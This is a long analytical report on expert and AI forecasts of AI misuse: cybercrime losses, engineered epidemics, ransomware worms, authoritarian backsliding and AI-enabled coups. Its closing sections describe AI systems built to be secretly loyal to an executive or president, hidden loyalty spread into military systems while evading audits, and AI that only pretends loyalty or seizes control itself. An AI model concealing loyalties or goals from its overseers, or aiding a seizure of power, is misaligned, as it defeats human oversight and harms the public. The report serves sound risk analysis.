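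Optimists and pessimists largely agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and the rest of society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections. This argument works best for dangers that grow gradually. With a contagious engineered virus, there might be no smaller disaster beforehand, since the first successful attack could also be the worst.

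Wave 9 comes closest to forecasting misuse alone in a question about cybercrime. Losses reported to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Many respondents expected fraud using deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. Those with high forecasts argued that AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits are hard to fix.

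Losses would more than double even if progress were slow, so about half of the growth that experts expect in the rapid scenario would also happen in the slow one. Annual losses of $70 billion spread over a huge number of frauds also differ from a single attack that disables a country's hospitals. The forecast supports the view that AI will help criminals, but it is of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

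Wave 9 also covered whether governments will restrict access to the strongest models, which affects misuse and power concentration in opposite directions. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and that new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought such voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

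On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not resolve the forecast because the models had already been released. The panel was evenly split on restriction by 2030, so its estimates of harm presumably average over futures with quite different levels of access.

### Two more authoritarian economies

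The Forecasting Research Institute measured political risk with the Democracy Index, published by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those with 4 or less as authoritarian. China and Russia are currently the only authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies. Panellists forecast how many of the top ten would be authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay at about two.

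Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that four or more of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, and a 5% chance that five or more will be. The institute describes a total of four as backsliding by two of today's eight large democracies: the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. If the top ten is redrawn in 2040, the total could also rise because an authoritarian country has overtaken one of these democracies economically.

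The percentages are probably less exact than they look. LEAP often fixes a probability and has experts supply the date or quantity that goes with it, as with the one-in-four chance of $93 billion in cybercrime losses. The round figures of 25% and 5% suggest that it did the same here, so that experts named a number of countries for each probability. Since countries come in whole numbers, answers of this kind leave the probability itself rather loose. Two imaginary experts illustrate the problem:

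| Authoritarian states in the top ten, 2040 | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 52% |
| Three | 19% | 8% |
| Four | 20% | 30% |
| Five | 6% | 10% |
| **Four or more** | **26%** | **40%** |

For both experts, four is the highest total with at least a 25% chance of being reached, and five is the highest with at least a 5% chance. They would give identical answers even though one thinks a total of four or more is much more likely than the other does. If LEAP did collect the forecast this way, it would be safer to read the 25% as "25% or somewhat more".

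Panellists who gave high numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly towards less democratic ones. The main argument for a low number is that two of the eight countries would have to fall remarkably far by 2040. The EIU has a "hybrid" class between democracy and authoritarianism, so a government could rig elections and harass the press for years without its country being classed as authoritarian.

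Four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies would still fall far short of extreme power concentration. China and Russia already count as authoritarian, and neither government has power over everyone else. The four states might be rivals, and each one's rulers would need the cooperation of officials and soldiers. Any of them could become freer after 2040. The index measures how a country is governed in a given year, while lock-in depends on whether anyone could change that later.

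A low number would not rule out extreme power concentration either. In the story of Apex AI, the executives never take over openly, so America's score on the index might have dropped without coming near 4. A seizure of power in the country with the leading AI companies is one of the most dangerous cases, but an AI-enabled coup in the United States alone would only raise the total from two to three. It would not count toward the 25% unless a second country also became authoritarian.

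The forecast also does not establish that AI would cause the backsliding. A world where AI has progressed rapidly may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI's effects. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a tense rivalry between the great powers. If it develops, governments spend heavily on AI, so rapid progress has a 40% chance, and they also curb civil liberties, so backsliding has a 30% chance. Without the rivalry the two chances are 10% and 5%. In this example AI has no influence on politics whatever. But 80% of the worlds with rapid progress have the rivalry, compared with 40% of the others, so the chance of backsliding differs:

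- With rapid progress: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- Without rapid progress: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

The institute says that its scenarios only "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. The problem is less serious for the catastrophe forecasts, because they count only disasters related to AI, whereas a country's place on a democracy index can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The panellists' reasons suggest that many of them had a causal effect in mind, but don't show how large they thought it was.

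Even the size of the difference between the scenarios is uncertain. The institute's summary compares a 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states under rapid AI progress with a median of about two when no assumption is made about progress. Both figures could come from the same distribution, since an expert might consider two the most likely number and still give a 25% chance of four or more, regardless of AI progress. Measuring the difference would also require the chance of four or more under slow progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticized the institute's blog post on an earlier wave for leaving out nuance in the full report.

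### Later forecasts and open platforms

The next wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits and had no new questions on misuse or power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. So the panel did not see the rapid scenario as simply the bad one. But some respondents doubted that people would share widely in the wealth from AI, a concern about distribution similar to the one in the MIT study's power centralization category.

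In September the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median answer of four leading models. The first four were two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). Their median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than double those of LEAP's experts. However, the individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the lowest was below the experts' 2%.

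AIRO has separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics and for cyber incidents, which are closer to misuse than the catastrophe question is. They concern cumulative harm, and a threshold can be met through deaths, illness or economic damage, with $220 billion treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. "Human-caused" could also cover a laboratory leak. AIRO also forecasts AI-enabled human disempowerment. Unless that forecast separates rule by a few people from rule by AI systems, it combines the two and doesn't give the chance of extreme power concentration.

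It is unclear how much weight the models' answers deserve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this success fades on less ordinary ones. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first on the list of challenges. The models are also not an independent check on human opinion. Each model searches the web before it answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and could find LEAP's results there.

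Anyone can submit a forecast on open platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the forecasts. Alexander complains that these platforms cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that people can exploit the exact wording of the rules for settling them. Both risks would be hard to handle this way, because a forecaster who predicted lock-in by 2100 would wait most of a lifetime for the result, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to settle the question.

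Some forecasts do cover democracy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies, including forecasts for six events from Bright Line Watch's own survey of experts. But AI's role there is to make some of the forecasts, and we can't tell from the probability of a political event how much AI would have contributed to it.

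Such platforms generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about one million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The study found that forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The forecasts covered periods ranging from hours to years, so they are a poor test of anyone's ability to predict a catastrophe or a dictatorship several decades away.

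## How likely do specialists think AI-assisted mass attacks are?

In the largest survey of biological risk from AI, the median specialist gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems, which one model had done by April 2025. Computer security specialists gave much higher estimates for a smaller event, a computer worm that does at least $10 billion of damage. These surveys cover narrower events than LEAP's forecasts. They also measured how much specialists expected particular AI abilities to change the risk, which helps to separate the risk that AI adds from the total.

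### The biological risk study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, a combination few members of LEAP or the MIT panel had.

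Respondents first gave the chance of the epidemic in 2028 with no conditions attached. They then imagined that AI models had achieved a particular test result in the first quarter of 2026, and gave the chance again. They did this for 13 different results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

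| Scenario | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar. If the yearly chance stayed constant, 0.3% would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years and 1.5% would mean one about every 67 years.

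The order of the second and third rows is surprising. The median expert gave a slightly higher figure for a world where AI does well on a test than for one where half of untrained people can make a live virus, even though the latter sounds much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, or respondents may have taken the test result as a sign that AI had advanced quickly in general and included everything else such an AI could do in their estimates. In that case, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects more than the effect of skill at virology troubleshooting.

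### When models passed the tests

Most experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected it to match a top team of virologists on a virology test after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well teams of virologists did on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

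Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the forecast for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same year, and the median was again 0.3%. Their definition of the event was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panel had a different mix of people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone failed to update, but it suggests that the actual test result raised specialists' forecasts less than the first panel had expected.

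The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave a chance of 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The event includes more than attacks, because Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases from laboratories as "human-caused", and neither survey's baseline requires AI to have played a part.

The later survey was mainly about a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's usefulness in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from summer 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were known, the forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

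| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know this work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so small a group.

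The experiment was also small. With 153 participants, those percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered the success rate by as much as 9 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6, and a 6-point rise would have nearly doubled it. The result is therefore strong evidence against the 27% that forecasters expected, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

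Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result of the experiment. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may come from conformity, because they had also seen each other's forecasts.

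AI therefore did better than forecasters expected on tests of knowledge and worse at helping beginners in a laboratory. Which error matters more depends on whether newer models close the gap between knowledge and practical help. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the experiment in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. A stronger result would raise the forecasters' risk estimates, though less than proportionally. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

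### From ability to epidemic

A fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the other steps separately. The report covers one danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, and leaves out states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. It multiplies estimates of six things:

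- how many people there are at each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would get past the authorities and other defences
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI has passed two thresholds. In this scenario, an experiment finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges that AI can help produce a satisfactory plan for an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (90% range: 0.15% to about 13%).

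Intent has a large effect on this result. In the model, AI increases the number of people able to carry out such an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but increases the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people have less training, and Righetti thinks they are also less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would attempt an attack in a given year, compared with 0.06 in a million science graduates with AI's help. The estimate for graduates is double what it would be without AI, because Righetti reasons that people are more likely to attempt something they might succeed at. Nobody can check numbers this small against experience. If the true figure for graduates were five times higher, AI would add far more risk, and this is in effect what Amodei fears about disturbed loners with a virologist's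 ability.

Failed defence and bad luck account for the rest. Righetti estimates that a release has about a one-in-five chance of becoming an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it does. The expected toll rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000 once AI passes the two thresholds, and to 50,000 if AI can also help identify dangerous new viruses. The 90% range for that last figure is 3,000 to 984,000.

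Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Because they had read Righetti's reasoning, their estimates support the report less than independent ones would. The rough agreement with the survey of 46 experts isn't independent either, because Righetti also co-authored that study.

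Disagreements about each step multiply, so if two people differ threefold on each of four steps, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ 81-fold. That makes the gap between 0.005% and 1% in the later survey easier to understand. One long-running dispute in biology is about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and find hard to write down. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal will expect most AI-coached beginners to fail, however good the advice.

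*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the sceptical case before either survey. It reviewed research on chatbots that supply information and on specialised AI tools for designing biological agents, and judged the existing studies to be immature and often speculative. The Active Site experiment addressed part of that criticism by using a better method, and its result for models from mid-2025 favoured the sceptics. It provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. Experts were still hotly debating the size of the danger in August 2026, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026).

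### A ten-billion-dollar worm

The nearest equivalent for computer attacks is Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), which covers worms that destroy or lock up data. Worms are programs that spread by themselves from one machine to another. Two worms of this kind in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever, costing roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Halstead and Righetti think slightly different versions could have cost around $100 billion.

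Both attacks relied on powerful break-in tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti argue that building such tools is much harder than any other part of making a worm, and that plenty of people would release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then put such attacks out of reach for most attackers other than states.

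Between 17 and 21 security experts and superforecasters took part in each round of a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimated the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, first assuming no further improvement in AI, then assuming that an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the necessary tools within three months and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%.

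The 41% chance is for $10 billion in damage, which is a tenth of the MIT study's financial threshold for catastrophe, and a worm could do that much damage without killing anyone. Assuming no further AI progress, the survey's median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. Those figures are closer to estimates of a cyber catastrophe.

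Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The estimated chances of a $10 billion worm imply expected losses of about $2.4 billion a year for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters, before any new AI ability. When asked directly for the year's total losses from worms, experts estimated $15 billion and superforecasters $10 billion. The second question included smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the damage and call the higher baselines implausible. They suggest treating all the estimates as guides to the order of magnitude.

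Their own model also multiplies steps: whether a type of attacker has the ability, whether at least one of them would be willing, and how much damage would follow. It does this for five types of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and then combines them. If *p* is the yearly chance of an attack by each type, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

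With invented chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for three types and zero for the others, the combined chance is 31.6%. Adding them would give 35%, which is too high because it double-counts years with more than one attack. Experts, superforecasters and the authors roughly agreed on the overall risk but disagreed about who would cause it. They differed most over whether states would be willing to release a worm and how capable the middle tier of attackers already is. People who give similar totals can therefore hold incompatible views about which defences would work.

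In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different cyberattacks, each based on the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. For one model, nine security experts gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of harm than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more when they had to imagine AI that could do harder tasks, which are the cases that matter most for catastrophe. AI available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

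The worm survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026. In the report's summary, the median forecast for when AI would reach the crucial ability is 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. The report's account of the first round gives 2032 and 2030. Three months after the survey closed, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecast dates conservative.

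Respondents had also missed a change in the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the longest security tasks AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw newer models exceed the revised trend. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 39% of hard challenges against real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category.

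The 41% chance of a $10 billion worm assumed that moderately skilled hackers had the ability and that nobody restricted the model, so it is not an estimate of the current risk. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti therefore judge that AI has not met their condition, but they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted copy of a model like Mythos would. Success in tests also overstates what an attacker could do against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had no active defenders.

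### Total risk and the part AI adds

Someone deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs to know the total risk of an epidemic, whatever its cause. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much risk the model would add. The specialist estimates allow a rough separation of the two:

| Event, in one year | Baseline | With the AI ability | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
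| Epidemic from a lone attacker, Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1% | 0.85 points |
| Epidemic from a lone attacker, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| $10 billion worm, median expert | about 12% | 41% | about 29 points |
| $10 billion worm, median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | about 10 points |

In every row, AI accounts for at least two-thirds of the risk in the scenario where it has the ability. But AI may not gain that ability, so the last column is a rough upper limit on the risk that AI adds on average across possible futures.

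The studies also define their baselines differently. Murray and colleagues start from a world with little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti start from the AI that existed at the time of the survey, so their baseline would include an attack that used a 2025 chatbot. The biological study starts from an ordinary forecast for 2028, which already includes whatever AI progress the respondent expected.

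This makes its baseline higher than the risk without the new ability. Suppose a respondent gave 0.3% overall, 1.5% if AI passed the virology test by early 2026, and a 10% chance that it would. The risk if AI did not pass, *r*, would then follow from:

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × *r*

This gives *r* = 0.17%, so the 10% chance that AI passed would account for half of the baseline, and passing would add 1.33 percentage points instead of 1.2. If the respondent had thought the chance of passing was 20%, *r* would be zero, which is implausible. The two answers make sense only if the respondent thought early success was unlikely.

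The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the biology experts how safeguards would change their estimates if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts were to assume that AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against users who try to trick them into giving forbidden help, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. With all these measures in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline of 0.3%.

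The experts' answers are better evidence that the total risk could stay low than that the measures would cancel nearly all the risk AI adds. Checks on DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so the baseline risk without AI would fall too. If the checks alone reduced that baseline to 0.2%, AI would still double the risk with the measures in place.

Opinions about safeguards were more divided in the worm survey. The median respondent thought a proprietary model with protections against misuse would pose less risk than one anyone could download, and that giving software companies and other vetted defenders four months with the unrestricted model before its general release would also reduce the risk. Some respondents thought either measure would achieve little, because protections mostly stop unskilled attackers and a capable group might steal the model and sell its services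 to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough to repair so much software.

Restrictions by the leading companies are also effective only until a comparable model is free to download. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones, and the gap was smaller in later tests. The institute cautions that these results do not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent advances of models such as Mythos.

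## How likely do researchers think an AI-enabled seizure of power is?

The main estimate for an AI-enabled coup comes from one researcher answering an interviewer's question, whereas panels of specialists have estimated the risk of epidemics and computer worms. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, put the chance of such a coup in the United States at roughly 10% and called the figure "very made up". Hardly anyone else has published a probability for this kind of event since 2025. Older estimates are lower, but they are for a far more extreme outcome, a tyranny that lasts a thousand years or longer. The economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of one at 5% over the next thousand years, and 80,000 Hours put it at about 0.3% over the next century.

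### From two uncertain steps to 10%

Davidson gave the 10% estimate in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked about the risk to the United States without specifying a time period. Davidson gave reasons only when Filan asked for them, so the estimate may not have been based on those reasons. Davidson thought an AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, was about equally likely.

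The reasoning begins with conditions that Davidson considers likely. A very small number of companies develop AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government either takes control of how people use it or leaves that control with the companies, and either way a few people end up with a lot of power. The companies' chief executives face few constraints, and they will probably want somewhat more influence and use AI to get it. As an example, Davidson accuses Elon Musk of altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote Musk's political views.

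Two further steps are less certain. At some point an executive has to decide on something egregious, such as secretly making the company's AI loyal to the executive, before the rest of the world has put up safeguards. Then the plan has to work. Davidson suggested about 40% for each step, which gives:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

The earlier conditions are likely but not certain, so they bring this down further. Davidson gave no figure for them. To arrive at 10%, they would need a joint probability of about 63%:

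0.63 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 10%

Four independent conditions with an 89% chance each would have this effect. Davidson may also just have rounded down.

The first 40% covers every leading executive over the whole period, so the chance for any one of them is lower. If three companies were equally likely to produce a plotter, independently of each other, each would need only a 16% chance. Small changes to the two guesses change the result a lot. With 30% for each step, it falls to just under 6%, and with 50%, the most Davidson would give them, it rises to about 16%. Nothing in the interview shows that 40% is a better guess than 30% or 50%.

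While explaining all this, Davidson began to wonder whether 10% was too low. Both uncertain steps described a coup by a company, but a president could also stage one, and perhaps the two risks should be added. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Both routes need very powerful AI in few hands, so they are not really independent, but accounting for this barely changes the result. If both depend on the same 63% chance and each then has a 16% chance, the total is about 18.5%.

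Whether a coup by a president is as likely as one by a company matters more, but Davidson did not estimate the two separately. Davidson also gave the original 10% in answer to a question about all kinds of coups, so it may already have included coups by presidents. The 19% therefore illustrates how far Davidson's own reasoning could move the estimate, and Davidson has not adopted it.

### Which coups the 10% covers

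Davidson had given the same number, with a time horizon, a month earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, released on 17 July 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* includes a transcript. When the host asked about the next 30 years, Davidson guessed "10% or something" and added that this was about the United States. The Cognitive Revolution's introduction gives the figure without naming the country, so a reader could easily mistake it for a worldwide estimate.

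A worldwide estimate would have to be higher. Davidson thinks the risk is greater in China and Russia, where the rulers have already completed at least half of the steps towards total control, but has not estimated it. In those countries, AI would mostly help a ruler strengthen an existing autocracy.

Davidson gave no figure for the next five years either, although the Future of Life Institute lists one among the topics of the episode. Davidson said only that it was impossible to rule out a very fast sequence, in which AI automates AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and the seizure of power follows a year after that. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over 30 years would mean 1.7% over five. But Davidson expects the risk to rise and then fall. Once AI runs much of the government and the army, it could make a coup almost impossible, if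 its developers have built it to preserve the balance of power. If the dangerous period falls within the next 30 years, an estimate with no time limit should be about the same as a 30-year estimate, which may be why Davidson gave 10% both times.

Davidson would put the risk from existing political trends, without AI, at about 2%, so AI adds about eight percentage points if the 10% is the total. The comparison suggests that Davidson's estimate includes gradual coups, in which an elected leader removes one check after another, as happened in Venezuela. AI does not have to be especially powerful to help with that, and Davidson thinks the systems of 2025 could already do much of the surveillance and censorship. Ruling without anyone's cooperation would require far more capable AI. Both outcomes seem to count towards the 10%, though the second would be much worse and much harder to reverse.

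A coup in the United States could also affect other countries. Davidson doubts that a democratic America would try to dominate the rest of the world, partly because many of its powerful groups would object and partly because American companies would compete to sell AI abroad cheaply. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices or stop selling. Davidson has given no probability that a coup would lead to worldwide control or to lock-in.

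Adding the 10% for a coup to the 10% for AI takeover would count some futures twice. For example, plotters might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose it to those systems.

### How AI could replace accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the report behind these interviews, contains no probability of a coup. It expressly makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power, which is one of the two uncertain steps in Davidson's estimate. It does give a 40% chance that, within four months of AI fully automating AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

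The report is more useful on the other uncertain step, whether a plot could work. It describes three ways in which AI could give plotters what they now need other people for:

| Mechanism | Who could best use it | What the plotter needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly obey one leader | A head of state | AI must replace soldiers or officials, and nobody must block the leader's demand for obedience |
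| AI systems are secretly loyal | An AI company executive | The loyalty must escape detection until the systems are in the army or government |
| Only a few people have the most capable AI | Either | Their lead must be large, and they must turn it into force or political power |

The mechanisms reinforce each other. In one fictional scenario, the head of a single US government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has them build hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those the army buys, and eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

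A plotter could seize power with only part of the army, which makes success more likely than if they needed all of it. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers expect them to, because nobody wants to fight on the losing side. That is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. With automated forces, Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

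### What could make a plot fail

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult for a company to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the systems were still unreliable, training left records, and employees had tools for examining a model closely. Even if nobody noticed at first, someone who had kept a copy of the model could expose the plot five years later with a newly invented test.

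More capable AI could remove some of these obstacles. An executive could leave the work to AI systems, with no human witnesses, and each generation of AI could pass its loyalty on to the next. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit. But better AI should also improve detection, and Davidson thinks a company might not know until quite late whether it could get away with a plot.

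Getting the loyalty into weapons would be harder still, and Davidson says it might be impossible. A company's general-purpose model would probably not control every drone and robot directly. The military would have hundreds of specialised systems, and the loyal AI would have to help design them so that the plotters kept control of them all. Contractors would review the designs, and the military would already be looking for Chinese sabotage.

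Filan suggested that fear of the AI itself might also deter plotters, since a system able to hide its loyalty to an executive could also be hiding goals of its own. Even an executive who was 95% sure of the system would be accepting a 5% chance of helping AI to take over, and executives of AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had already decided to release the system would have accepted most of that risk anyway. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would have to spread the system through the army faster than rivals spread theirs, and that a company worried about losing control of AI would hesitate to do so.

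Competition between AI companies could make a plot to seize power much harder. If the army bought AI systems from two companies, each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot controlled by the other's. This safeguard would disappear if one company pulled far ahead. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink because costs are rising, because automated research could widen a small lead, and because a government might merge the companies into one project. They acknowledge, however, that in one dataset only four groups had trained models near the front of the field between 2000 and 2020, while more than twenty have since, and that companies can also catch up cheaply or steal a rival's model.

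The likelihood of a company coup depends heavily on how fast AI progress becomes. Downloadable models were only months behind the best ones in the AI Security Institute's tests, so people who expect steady progress have good reason to put the likelihood below 10%. But if AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks it might, a four-month lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart.

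A president would have fewer technical problems, because he could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson believes this would violate the intention of the US Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. The main obstacles are institutional. American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and would probably refuse to help a president carry out a coup. Davidson expects that protection to last until machines can fully replace them, since a leader who needs people to operate the machines also needs their consent. Congress could also act in time by passing a law on whom automated weapons must obey.

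History offers some guidance on how likely a president is to seize power, but very little on how likely a company is to do so. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but elected leaders have dismantled democratic checks in Venezuela and, to a lesser extent, in Hungary. The nearest precedent for a company coup is one that an American fruit company arranged in a much poorer country to protect its business. Scott Alexander also has doubts about company coups. An estimate that attributed most of the risk to presidents would be easier to defend historically than one based, like Davidson's, on executives' ambitions.

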